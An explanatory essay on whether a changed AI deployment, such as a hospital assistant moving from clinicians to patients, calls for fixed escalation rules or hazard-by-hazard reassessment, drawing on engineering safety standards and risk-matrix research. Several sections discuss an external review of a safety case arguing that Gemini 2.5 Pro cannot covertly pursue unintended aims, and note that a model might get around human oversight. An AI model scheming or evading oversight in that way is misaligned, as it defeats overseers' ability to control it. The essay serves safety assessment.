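# Fixed Escalation Rules and Case-by-Case Reassessment When AI Deployment Conditions Change

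## What are the two ways to respond when an AI system is used under new conditions?

Developers, companies and regulators judge an AI system safe for a specific use, group of users and set of checks. These conditions usually change, for example when the system gains users or tools, loses a human reviewer, or spreads from one department to the general public. The earlier judgement may then no longer hold, even though the system itself is the same. The organisation can either tighten its safety requirements by an amount it fixed in advance, or analyse each possible harm again and base the requirements on the result. Regulators of medical devices, nuclear plants and aircraft have faced the same choice for decades.

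Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to draft medication advice from patients' charts. A clinician reads every draft, corrects it and decides what the patient hears. The hospital then offers the same assistant directly to patients at home, who type in their questions and read the answers alone. The users, the setting and the checks on the assistant's answers have all changed, even though the model is the same.

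The hospital is imaginary, but real ones are taking similar steps. Pennic (2026) reported in *Atlantic Health and K Health Embed PatientGPT into MyChart* that a US health system had added an AI assistant to its patient portal, where it offers personalised guidance and same-day virtual primary care.

A change of users alone can matter a great deal. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study published in February 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios. Some had help from one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was worse than the control group. In 16 of the 30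 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, people often left it out of their final answer. Neither exam-style benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted these failures.

All three models are now old, the participants were acting out a scenario, and their task was to recognise a condition and decide where to seek care rather than manage medication. The study also didn't include clinicians as users, so it doesn't measure the effect of the hospital's change. It does show that testing a model alone can miss most of the problems that occur when ordinary people use it.

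### Hazard, risk and deployment conditions

A hazard is a specific way in which the system could cause harm. For example, the assistant might state a dose ten times too high or miss an interaction between two drugs. Severity is how bad the harm would be, and likelihood is how probable it is. Writers on AI often use "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably, as *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out, but safety engineers define risk as a hazard's severity and likelihood taken together. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) finds the same definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, on which many international product-safety standards are based.

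Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, write risk as an expected value:

R = Σ L(ω) · p(ω)

Each ω is one possible outcome of using the system, L(ω) is the amount of harm in that outcome, and p(ω) is its probability. The probabilities depend on both the system and its surroundings. A wrong dose harms nobody if a clinician strikes it out, but it may well harm a patient who sees it on their phone. This is why R can rise even if the model doesn't change, and why Banerjee and Raju hold that risk is not a property of a model alone.

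The formula is hard to apply because nobody observes L or p directly, a limitation acknowledged in its source. Most organisations therefore use risk tiers, which are a few ordered levels, each with its own requirements. One example is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose AI models in the EU. Signatories define measurable tiers for each major risk they identify, mainly by what the model can do, and describe the protections each tier would require.

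Deployment conditions are everything about a system's use that can change while the model stays the same, including who uses it, for what purpose, with which tools and permissions, at what scale and under what human checking. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, similarly separate factors inside a system, such as its capabilities, from factors outside it. They divide the outside factors into the deployment context (the use case and the environment), the affordances (the resources and opportunities the system has for affecting the world) and the permissions (what it is authorised to do with them). A trigger is the event or measurement that sets off a response, and it can come from any of these conditions.

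| What changes | How it might look at the hospital | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Patients replace clinicians | Readers are less able to spot a wrong answer |
| Purpose | The assistant advises on starting a drug, where it once only drafted dosing notes | Earlier tests may not cover the new task |
| Tools and permissions | The assistant can send a prescription to a pharmacy | An error becomes an action |
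| Human checking | A clinician reads one draft in twenty, or none | More errors reach the patient |
| Scale | One ward becomes a whole region | The same error happens more often |
| Internal or public use | A staff tool becomes a public app | Strangers can probe it for weaknesses |
| Connection to other systems | Another AI system writes the summary that the assistant reads | Errors pass from one system to the next |

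Most of these items also appear in the European Commission's list of risk sources, which includes access to tools, the level of human oversight, the release strategy, the number of users and interactions with other AI systems. The last two rows of the table are easy to underrate. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that even fairly limited systems can be difficult to control at sufficient scale or once people connect them to consequential decisions.

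Several conditions also tend to change together. The hospital's decision alters the users, the checking and the public exposure at once, and probably the scale too. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper about robots and other physical AI systems, warns that a safety claim can lapse without any obvious failure.

### What each response means for the hospital

A blanket escalation rule tightens requirements by a fixed amount whenever a stated condition is met, without analysing whether each hazard has grown. Suppose the hospital's rule is that any system moving from professional users to the public goes up one risk tier. The launch to patients meets that condition, so staff apply the next tier's requirements to every hazard on the list, with more testing, closer logging and faster incident reporting.

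*CORTEX* (2025), a scoring scheme for AI systems in operation, comes close to this. It adjusts a system's score with a modifier for exposure, which is 0.80 to 0.90 for systems with wide external reach and lower for internal tools. A separate modifier for leftover risk is usually between 0.75 and 0.85 where a system lacks safeguards such as human oversight or logging. An assessor still uses some judgement to pick the value within the range. But the modifiers apply to the system as a whole, not to each hazard.

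Under case-by-case reassessment, the hospital reanalyzes each hazard under the new conditions and sets requirements based on the results. A wrong dose is now more likely to reach a patient because there is no longer a clinician to catch it, so the hospital might have a pharmacist approve any advice about high-risk drugs. A server failure is no more likely to destroy stored records than before, so the backup arrangements stay the same. Patients may misread advice that a clinician would have understood, so the hospital runs trials with real patients before launch, as Bean and colleagues recommend for public medical use. The analysis might lead to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for this use in this setting. It might instead lead the hospital to drop the plan.

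Reassessment can be partial. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* sets out a scheme in which every safety-relevant change gets an impact analysis. A minor change may then need only a few targeted tests, while changes to such things as the system's core behaviour or its exposure to hazards call for a renewed evaluation of the whole system.

### Fixing the response, or only the moment

The hospital's launch would trigger a fixed rule that already exists in American law. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and under its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), some advice software for clinicians falls outside the legal definition of a device. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria, one of which is that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation themselves, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. This criterion is meant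 to address automation bias, people's tendency to over-rely on suggestions from automated systems. Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers, however, meets the definition of a device. If the hospital's assistant qualified for the exclusion while clinicians used it, it would lose the exclusion as soon as patients replaced them, regardless of what a hazard analysis would have found.

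The rule determines the legal category, but not everything that follows from it. The FDA applies its existing digital-health policies to patient software, and for some functions it does not intend to enforce the device requirements, given its current understanding of the risks.

Many real regimes go further in this direction, with rules that fix only when someone must reassess the system, and the requirements then depend on what the reassessment finds. Companies that sign the European Commission's chapter run light evaluations at trigger points they define in advance, for example by elapsed time, training compute, user access or the tools available to the model. They also update their risk report when they have reasonable grounds to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds, such as a material change in the model's tools, its use or its integration into other systems. If a company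 deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before the changed version goes on the market.

A policy that sets out in advance when to reassess an AI system is easy to mistake for a blanket escalation rule, because both have a predefined trigger. They differ in what happens once the trigger is met. A blanket escalation rule imposes a fixed list of stricter requirements, whereas a reassessment policy requires only an assessment, so the response is still decided case by case.

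The two responses can also be combined. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends setting capability thresholds in advance where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, and reassessing regularly as evidence accumulates. The hospital could use a temporary step-up, applying the higher tier from the day of launch until the reassessment is finished.

### Changes in degree and changes in kind

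Some changes make a known hazard larger or more likely, and an increase in scale is the clearest example. A mild error that occurs once in ten thousand conversations appears about every three months at a hundred conversations a day, and ten times a day at a hundred thousand. It is the same hazard, already on the hospital's list. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) observes that whether a risk counts as low or high can depend on the unit of counting, because a minor harm looks negligible in each interaction but serious once it accumulates over a population.

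A change in kind creates a hazard that was absent from the earlier analysis. When clinicians used the assistant, it worked from the patient's chart. At home, it works from what the patient types, and the patient may not think to mention a herbal remedy or a supermarket painkiller. An answer that is correct for the details given can then be dangerous because of what was left out. The hospital's original list omits this hazard because it could not occur in that form under the old conditions. A rule that raises every existing requirement by one level therefore appears not to address it.

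### Four tests

Neither response is better in every respect, and four tests serve to compare them.

Predictability is whether the hospital can tell, before it commits to the launch, what it will have to do, how long that will take and what it will cost. The rules can also change, not just the systems. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's chapter asked for regular reviews, for example every two years, so that companies would know when to expect changes.

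Resistance to gaming means that nobody can lower the requirements without also lowering the risk. The hospital could avoid a trigger that mentions the public by calling its home service a "staff pilot". It could also appoint a friendly assessor who gives an optimistic estimate of the likelihood. Resistance to gaming depends heavily on the proxy, the easily measured quantity that stands in for the risk. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) finds that the usual proxies for AI, such as training compute or a safety score, are often incomplete or dependent on context.

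Over-conservatism means setting requirements stricter than the hazard warrants, which adds burdens but little or no safety. The EU's AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses systemic risk, which brings heavier duties. The same chairs had drafted assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have those duties. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, many of them far from the frontier, and wanted a quick way for companies to contest the presumption.

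The last test is whether, when conditions change in kind, the response reveals a new hazard and leads to requirements that address it. More logging and dosage tests would not prompt patients to mention the herbal remedy. A fresh analysis might, if someone conducting it thinks to ask what patients leave out.

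## What does raising every requirement by one level do to each hazard?

Organisations can write a blanket escalation rule in at least four ways. The choice affects how strict the result is, and for which systems.

### Four forms of the rule

The simplest fixed rule moves the assistant up one tier, as the hospital's does. How strict this is depends on the tier where the assistant started. Europe's Rule 11 for medical software similarly moved many products out of the lowest risk class at once.

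Another form applies the strictest class that any part of the system needs to the whole system. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, includes such a rule. According to IEC's basic guide (2004), one system usually performs several safety functions, and unless these are sufficiently independent of one another, the entire system has to meet the requirements of the most demanding one. If wrong doses put the hospital's assistant in tier 3 while its appointment reminders need only tier 1, the reminders go to tier 3 as well. The hospital can avoid this by running the reminders on a separate system.

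A rule can also treat a threshold as crossed whenever nobody can rule out that it has been, as Anthropic has done with its AI Safety Levels. The hospital would then have to meet the stricter tier until it could show that patients don't act on wrong doses. Knowing less would mean stricter requirements, but this would give the hospital a reason to find out.

Finally, a rule can attach a fixed set of controls to everything above a cut-off, as the EU's AI Act does with its presumption about training compute. A hospital rule might require an on-call pharmacist for any assistant with more than 10,000 patient users. The requirement would be the same at 10,001 users as at ten million, and an assistant with 9,999 users would not have to meet it.

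### What one level is worth

The effect of moving up a level depends on how the levels differ. Engineers outside AI have used such levels for decades, and in some cases the difference between one level and the next has a definite size.

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Each SIL applies to a safety function, which is something a system does to control a particular hazard. The IEC's guide gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Its safety function is to cut power to the motor and stop the blade within one second when someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more. The SIL sets how reliably this function must work, and engineers derive it from how bad an injury could be and how often people lift the cover. In the guide's example, the function needs SIL 2. The same machine might need a higher level if the factory began cleaning the blade several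 times a day instead of monthly.

Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, gives the ranges for each level:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour (functions in frequent or continuous use) | Chance of failing when needed (functions needed once a year or less) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 |
| SIL 2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 |
| SIL 3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 |
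| SIL 4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 |

Each level allows a tenth as many dangerous failures as the level below. A SIL 4 function in continuous use is allowed less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours, or about 11,000 years.

Carmakers use ISO 26262, which is derived from IEC 61508 but sets its levels differently. Engineers rate each hazardous situation on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and rates how likely the vehicle is to be in that situation. Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and rates how well the people involved can avoid the harm, with C3 meaning they are least able to. A lookup table turns the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, or into "QM", meaning ordinary quality management is enough.

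The table is less arbitrary than it looks. As Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out, it amounts to adding up the three ranks. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. A situation rated S3, E3 and C2 therefore gets a B. Addition is defensible here because the scales are roughly logarithmic. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* infers from the standard's examples that neighbouring classes of exposure and controllability differ by a factor of about ten. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the quantities behind them:

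log(a × b) = log a + log b

However, an ASIL does not specify a failure rate. Under ISO 26262, manufacturers work out many of the numerical targets themselves, so moving from C to D requires more demanding development but does not guarantee a tenfold cut in failures. Krisper estimates that the effort differs by about a factor of two, but gives no data.

The three automotive scales carry over to AI fairly well. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. To judge how rigorous the argument needed to be, they rated severity as high, because severe harm was DeepMind's stated concern. Exposure depended on what DeepMind meant by "internal deployment", which might cover one research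 group or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. Controllability was uncertain because a model might get around human oversight. Together, these ratings pointed towards high criticality. Exposure and controllability both depend on deployment conditions.

Raising every requirement by one level has no effect on hazards already at the highest level, D. The US road-safety regulator NHTSA published an analysis of a generic steer-by-wire system, in which electronics replace the mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels. Its analysts rated six hazards. They gave four of them a D, including loss of steering control. They gave misleading feedback through the steering wheel a B and extra drag from the rear wheels an A. A one-level increase would leave the four D hazards unchanged and make requirements stricter only for the two mildest.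 The strictest-class form of the rule would make engineers treat a little extra drag as seriously as a total loss of steering.

### The hospital example in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the assistant gives wrong dose advice 100 times in every 100,000 answers. Clinicians catch 95% of these errors, so 5 get through. Patients at home catch 20%, so 80 get through. The launch therefore makes the hazard sixteen times larger.

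If one tier cuts errors tenfold, as a SIL does, the assistant makes 10 dose errors where it used to make 100. Patients catch 2 of them and 8 get through, which is still 60% more than before the launch. A second tier would cut this to 0.8, about a sixth of what the hospital originally accepted. Returning to the original level would take log10(16), or roughly 1.2 tiers, which a rule with whole steps cannot provide.

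| Hazard | Before launch | After launch | After launch, one tier up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose advice gets past the reader | 5 | 80 | 8 |
| An answer reveals another patient's data | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| A patient in crisis relies on the assistant | Not on the list | Unknown | No requirement |

*Invented figures, per 100,000 answers.*

The privacy hazard in the second row hasn't changed, because in this example a leak is equally likely whoever reads the answer. If the hospital was right to accept 2 leaks before, the extra tier is stricter than necessary. Fewer leaks are still welcome, but the money and staff time could have gone to dose errors, where one extra tier wasn't enough.

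The sixteenfold figure comes from a simple ratio:

growth = (1 − patients' catch rate) / (1 − clinicians' catch rate) = 0.80 / 0.05 = 16

The assistant's own error rate cancels out when the hospital calculates how much the hazard has grown, because the same 100 errors arise before and after the launch. The hospital therefore can't measure that growth by running more tests on the model alone. It would need to know how often each group of readers spots a mistake.

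The result also depends heavily on the share of errors the clinicians caught. If they had caught 80%, the hazard would have grown only fourfold, and one tier would have been more than enough. At 92%, it would have grown tenfold, which is exactly what one tier covers. At 99%, it would have grown eightyfold, and the hospital would have needed nearly two tiers. A difference of a few percentage points can therefore determine whether the fixed step is too big or too small, and most hospitals have probably never measured their clinicians' catch rate.

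An engineer using the automotive scales would raise the dose hazard by one level and leave the privacy hazard unchanged. Under ISO 26262, C2 means that at least 90% of people can usually avoid the harm. Clinicians who catch 95% of dose errors would fit that class, while patients who catch 20% would fall into C3. The scale is coarse, since patients who caught 85% of errors would also fall into C3, but using it changes the level of only the hazard that the launch has affected.

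Raising every requirement by one level does not address the hazard in the third row of the table. Someone with chest pain or suicidal thoughts may turn to the assistant when they should be calling for help, and the hospital's list has no such entry because no patient used the old version. IEC 61508 helps to explain why a higher tier leaves this gap. The standard separates what a safety function must do from how reliably it must do it, and the SIL covers only reliability. A more reliable interlock on the blade's cover does not protect someone who reaches in from underneath. Similarly, the hospital can require ten times the reliability from every existing safeguard and still have none that recognises an emergency and connects the patient to a person.

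All of this assumes that each tier delivers a tenfold cut. The hospital's next tier adds closer logging and faster incident reporting, which shorten the time an error goes unnoticed but don't stop the first patient from reading it. The European Commission's code doesn't assign failure rates to its tiers, so a step between them has no definite size.

### Why levels do not add up like quantities

Most risk tiers form an ordinal scale, which gives an order but no distances. Finishing places in a race are the standard example, because they show who came second but not how far behind. Krisper, following the psychologist S. S. Stevens, notes that addition and multiplication have no defined meaning on such a scale, though people routinely do both once labels like "high" and "moderate" are replaced with numbers like 3 and 2. Wolters Kluwer found an example in guidance from Britain's aviation regulator,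 where the numbers in a sample table imply that a "remote" and "hazardous" event is twice as risky as an "improbable" and "major" one.

Counting steps is unreliable even when the bands are a factor of ten apart. With bands of 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000 errors, a rise from 5 to 80 and a rise from 8 to 128 are both sixteenfold, but the first crosses one boundary and the second crosses two.

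Many organisations decide where a hazard starts on the ladder by using a risk matrix, a grid that combines ratings for frequency and severity into a risk level. The best-known critique of these matrices, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example under 10%. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, which Cox called range compression, and it can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

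Krisper illustrates that last error with an example from Cox that uses a US military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks count as frequent, but a one-ounce spill is "negligible" and a ten-pound spill is at least "marginal", so the matrix rates the first leak medium and the second high. Yet the first machine loses 52.5 pounds of fuel a week, compared with 10 pounds for the second.

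The errors are worst when severe events are rare and mild ones common. Cox illustrated this with a two-by-two matrix in which severity and frequency each run from 0 to 1, with a split at 0.5, and frequency = 0.75 − severity. A hazard with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35. Both are in the lower half, so its rating is "low", and its risk is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. A hazard with severity 0.6 has frequency 0.15. Its rating is "medium", but its risk is only 0.09. In this example, every "medium" hazard carries less risk than every "low" one, so a decision-maker would do better choosing at random.

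*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested whether a risk matrix would misorder real hazards, using twelve infection hazards from blood transfusion in Canada. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), the condition Cox had warned about, yet the matrix ordered the hazards sensibly, with every medium risk larger than every low one. A reversal appeared only when the researchers added four artificial data points generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. The real data did show range compression, with risks that differed a thousandfold all rated "low". The sample was small, and the severity values were the researchers' own judgements. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them.

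Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, defends matrices on more practical grounds, arguing that they give timely results, bring some consistency and prompt discussion that can be worth more than the rating itself. The claim that they also make risks easier to grasp has mixed support. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* reports two online experiments with 2,699 people, in which a matrix was not always better than plain text, and labels showing the scale's uneven spacing helped. Consultants at PrimaTech recommend using logarithmic axes and calibrating the matrix to the level of risk a company will tolerate. Logarithmic axes make addition legitimate, as in the automotive table, but the bands stay wide. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* notes that when neighbouring bands on both axes differ by a factor of ten, risks within a single cell can differ by a factor of 100.

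Cox wrote about how organisations rank hazards, not what they do when conditions change, and a rule that moves every hazard up one tier doesn't require multiplying ranks. But the rule starts from the existing tiers, so if a matrix has put a hazard one tier too low, it will still be one tier too low after the move, unless it already belonged in the top tier. And if a tier covers a hundredfold range, nobody can tell from the tier alone whether a tenfold cut is enough.

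### The case for the rule

The hospital can apply its rule on the day someone proposes the launch, because staff only need to establish whether the users would be members of the public. They don't need catch rates, and they couldn't know the patients' rate before any patient had used the system.

Rating each hazard takes longer than raising every requirement by one level, and it gives people much more to dispute. ISO 26262's definition of C2 leaves open which drivers count and how often "usually" is, as Electronic Design points out, and the chance of meeting black ice on a bridge is very different in Florida and in Manitoba. Krisper notes that engineers can measure exposure by how often a situation arises or by how long it lasts, and that switching between the two can change the rating entirely. If a drop from D to C halves the development effort, a manufacturer has good reason to argue over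 a borderline case. A rule with one plain condition removes most of these disputes, although people can still argue about whether the condition applies.

A step of the wrong size can also do a lot of good. The launch lets through 75 more dose errors per 100,000 answers, and raising the requirements by one tier removes 72 of them. That falls short of the hospital's original standard, but it's far better than leaving the requirements unchanged for several months while a team studies how patients read dosing advice. If the clinicians had been catching 99% of errors, the step would still remove 72 of the 79 extra ones. The hospital can get most of the benefit without knowing the true catch rate, provided that the next tier contains controls that reduce dose errors at all.

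The amount of unnecessary work depends on how many hazards the launch doesn't affect. If the hospital's list has twenty hazards and the change of users affects three of them, the rule raises three requirements usefully and seventeen needlessly.

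## How is a changed system reassessed hazard by hazard, and how much work does it take?

Someone has to go through all twenty hazards to find out which three the launch affects. Hospitals in England already have a legal duty to do this. Under the National Health Service (NHS) standard DCB0160, every organisation that deploys a digital health product must assess the risks to patients in its own circumstances and reassess them when the product changes. This is the job of a clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety, according to *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025). A companion standard, DCB0129, requires manufacturers to keep a hazard log and write a clinical safety case report, according to the NHS guide *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*.

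The paperwork differs from one industry to another, but the order of the work is much the same.

### The steps, applied to the hospital

The hospital first describes the system: the model and its version, its instructions, the records and tools it can access, who uses it, and who checks it. In the description of the home version, the patient replaces the clinician, and may be frightened and alone at two in the morning.

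Staff then mark every assumption in the old analysis that the launch has made false. "A clinician reads every draft" and "the assistant works from the patient's chart" are no longer true, but "we back up the records every night" still is. If the estimate for a hazard depended only on assumptions that are still true, staff can usually keep it, so the hospital doesn't have to redo the whole analysis.

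The next step is to list the hazards again, preferably without looking at the old list. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that people do this kind of work alone before comparing notes, to avoid groupthink. The hospital's new list includes the patient in crisis and the herbal remedy that nobody mentioned.

Each affected hazard then gets a new estimate. For dose errors, a closer analysis can break the earlier invented figures down by drug. Suppose 70 of the assistant's 100 dose errors involve high-risk drugs such as insulin, and the other 30 involve drugs for which a wrong dose usually does little harm.

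The hospital uses those estimates to choose its controls. It requires a pharmacist to approve any dose advice about a high-risk drug, and it assumes that pharmacists catch 95% of the errors they see.

| Dose errors that get past the reader | Before launch | After launch, nothing added | After launch, one tier up | After launch, pharmacist approves high-risk advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk drugs | 3.5 | 56 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
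| Other drugs | 1.5 | 24 | 2.4 | 24 |
| Total | 5 | 80 | 8 | 26.8 |

*Invented figures, per 100,000 answers. One tier up is again assumed to cut errors tenfold.*

Someone must now judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. More errors remain with the pharmacist than under the blanket escalation rule (26.8 against 8), but half as many involve high-risk drugs (2.8 against 5.6). If an error with a high-risk drug does k times as much harm as any other dose error, the expected harm is 5.6k + 2.4 under the rule and 2.8k + 24 with the pharmacist. The pharmacist is the better choice when k is above about 7.7. That seems likely for insulin, though another assessor might well choose a different k.

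The control also takes staff time. If 5% of answers concern high-risk drugs and each takes two minutes to check, the pharmacists will spend about 167 hours checking answers for every 100,000 the system gives.

Last, the hospital records when its conclusion will expire. It might pick a date six months away and list events that would make the conclusion expire sooner, such as a new version of the model or a decision to admit patients under 18.

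### Putting the reasoning into a safety case

A safety case lays out this reasoning so that other people can challenge it. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false, evidence as the facts that support it, such as test results, and an argument as the reasoning that connects the two.

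The hospital's main claim might be that the home assistant lets through no more high-risk dose errors than the ward version did. For evidence, the hospital could run a trial in which pharmacists look for errors that researchers have planted. It would then argue that the same pharmacists, working the same way, will do equally well after launch.

A defeater is a doubt that could overturn a claim. For example, pharmacists may read 20 answers a day in the trial but have to read 200 in practice. The software that decides which answers go to a pharmacist may also miss some high-risk questions. If it misses 10% of them, 7 of the 70 errors never reach a pharmacist, and patients fail to notice 8.1 high-risk errors instead of the 2.8 the hospital expected. That is worse than before the launch, and worse than the blanket rule for any value of k the hospital prefers. A hazard-by-hazard analysis can contain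 dozens of assumptions like this one, and a single wrong one may reverse its result.

Expiry conditions come in two forms. Validity boundaries are the limits within which the conclusion holds, such as "this model version, adult patients, no more than 50 answers per pharmacist per day". Re-evaluation triggers are events that require the hospital to reassess, such as a near miss or a change in what the assistant is allowed to do. A trigger can occur well before a boundary is crossed. For example, a run of near misses might show that the pharmacists are struggling at 40 answers a day.

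Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) give a worked example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. A fictional robotics company, RobotCorp, wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. The company's safety claim runs for three months and covers one exact configuration. If the company updates the model, even from Gemini 2.5 to a hypothetical 2.6, the new version can't add code to the product until staff have revalidated it. This is effectively a temporary step-up, though the paper doesn't call it that.

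Feakins and colleagues think most safety cases for advanced AI fall short of this. They criticise much of the literature for concentrating on the moment of deployment, whereas engineers in other fields maintain a safety case from early design until the system is retired. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) does treat the work as continuous, because threats, capabilities and the benefits of deployment change over time.

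### Six reviewers and one published safety case

Little public information exists about how long any of this takes for an advanced AI system. The best figure probably comes from *Lessons from External Review*, published in April 2026. Six people each spent about one day a week for three months checking Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, or roughly four person-months in total.

DeepMind had argued that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm covertly. DeepMind then used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

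The reviewers began by studying the method. Each then read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts. After that they examined its scope, drew up their own model of the system, worked out possible routes to harm, weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-cases, which are arguments for the opposite conclusion. They had little contact with DeepMind beyond a clarification at the start and comments on a draft near the end. (The evaluation group METR had closer contact with the developer when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports.)

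Many of the reviewers' findings concern the first and last steps of a reassessment. DeepMind had published no system model, so they couldn't tell whether the claim covered the language model alone or also its tools, memory and guardrails. The case applied to "internal deployment", but DeepMind did not explain which teams would use the model, for what tasks or under what checks. A later assessor would struggle to say whether the deployment conditions had changed, because nobody had written down the original conditions.

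DeepMind was also vague about how long its conclusion would hold. It informally expected the conclusion to apply to "immediate successors" within four months, but did not tie this to anything measurable. The reviewers considered this a fundamental problem because some of the abilities that could undermine the safety case, such as planning, also make a model more useful, so DeepMind would be working to improve them during those same months.

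Even "severe harm" was undefined, so the reviewers had to supply their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. They judged that the tests moderately supported narrow claims about the model's test performance, but only weakly supported the broader claims about what it could do in deployment.

Some of the gaps would be less serious if DeepMind had meant the safety case as research, since a research paper can reasonably leave more out. The reviewers couldn't establish whether DeepMind had meant it that way or had relied on it when deploying the model. They praised DeepMind for publishing it, found it more explicit than most public justifications, and described the gaps as typical of the field.

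Four person-months is hard to generalise from because it covers only one round of criticism of one argument, and leaves out the work of writing the case, running the tests and fixing the problems. But the reviewers also spent part of their time reconstructing material that a developer would normally have. They spotted many of the main problems on first reading, and could have sent the case back early if they had been in closer contact. Reassessing a well-documented system after a modest change should take much less work, but I know of no measurement of how much less.

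### What a larger computing budget can change

An assessor can easily forget to record how much computing the model was allowed to use. Many models now work through long tasks in steps, and evaluators cap the number of tokens (short chunks of text) a model may process. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found that tests with these caps can considerably understate what a model can do.

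AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, measures cybersecurity skill by the longest tasks a model completes 80% of the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. For the leading models, this rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, probably because longer tasks need more tokens and a fixed cap cuts off the longest ones first. In one simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget under 30 million tokens.

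The token budget matters for any safety case that relies on a model being unable to do something. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) points out that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. The same model that passed the original test could then exceed a risk threshold.

The effect of extra computing depends heavily on the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, allowing much more computing than usual. Average scores rose by about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although gains varied widely between models and the sample had only 12 problems. On HealthBench, where graders mark medical answers against physicians' criteria, the gain was 0.3 points. AISI suggests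 that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code.

Letting a model answer the same HealthBench question several times raised its best score by about 14 percentage points on a pass-or-fail measure. But models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so a patient who read only the last attempt would have missed much of the benefit.

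For the hospital, a larger token budget is probably a minor change as long as the assistant only gives advice. It could matter much more if the assistant began to write and run code on the hospital's systems. A rule that moved every system up a tier after a tenfold increase in tokens would treat both cases alike. A reassessment can distinguish between them, provided the original safety case recorded the budget.

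### When nobody does the reassessment

Organisations can fail to document safety assessments even when the law requires a separate one for every deployment. In early 2025, Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England, and 178 of them reported a total of 14,747 deployments of digital health products. Where organisations gave data on safety assurance, only 17.3% of deployments had both the manufacturer's and the hospital's safety case, and about 70% had no documented assurance.

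The study covered digital products of every kind and didn't measure why documents were missing. A missing document doesn't prove that nobody considered the risks. But no central body monitors compliance, and the workload is easy to underestimate. The median hospital trust reported 49 deployments. If each assessment took one week, a full-time safety officer would need most of a year to assess them all once, not counting any reassessments after supplier updates.

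Delay can also leave a review out of date by the time it appears. A three-month review that began on the day DeepMind published its safety case would have used up most of the four months for which DeepMind expected the conclusion to hold. The review actually appeared about eleven months after the safety case. Hospitals may have even less control over timing because, as *A Structured Approach* notes, outside suppliers can update a model without the system's owner having any say, so evidence about the old version may be out of date when it arrives.

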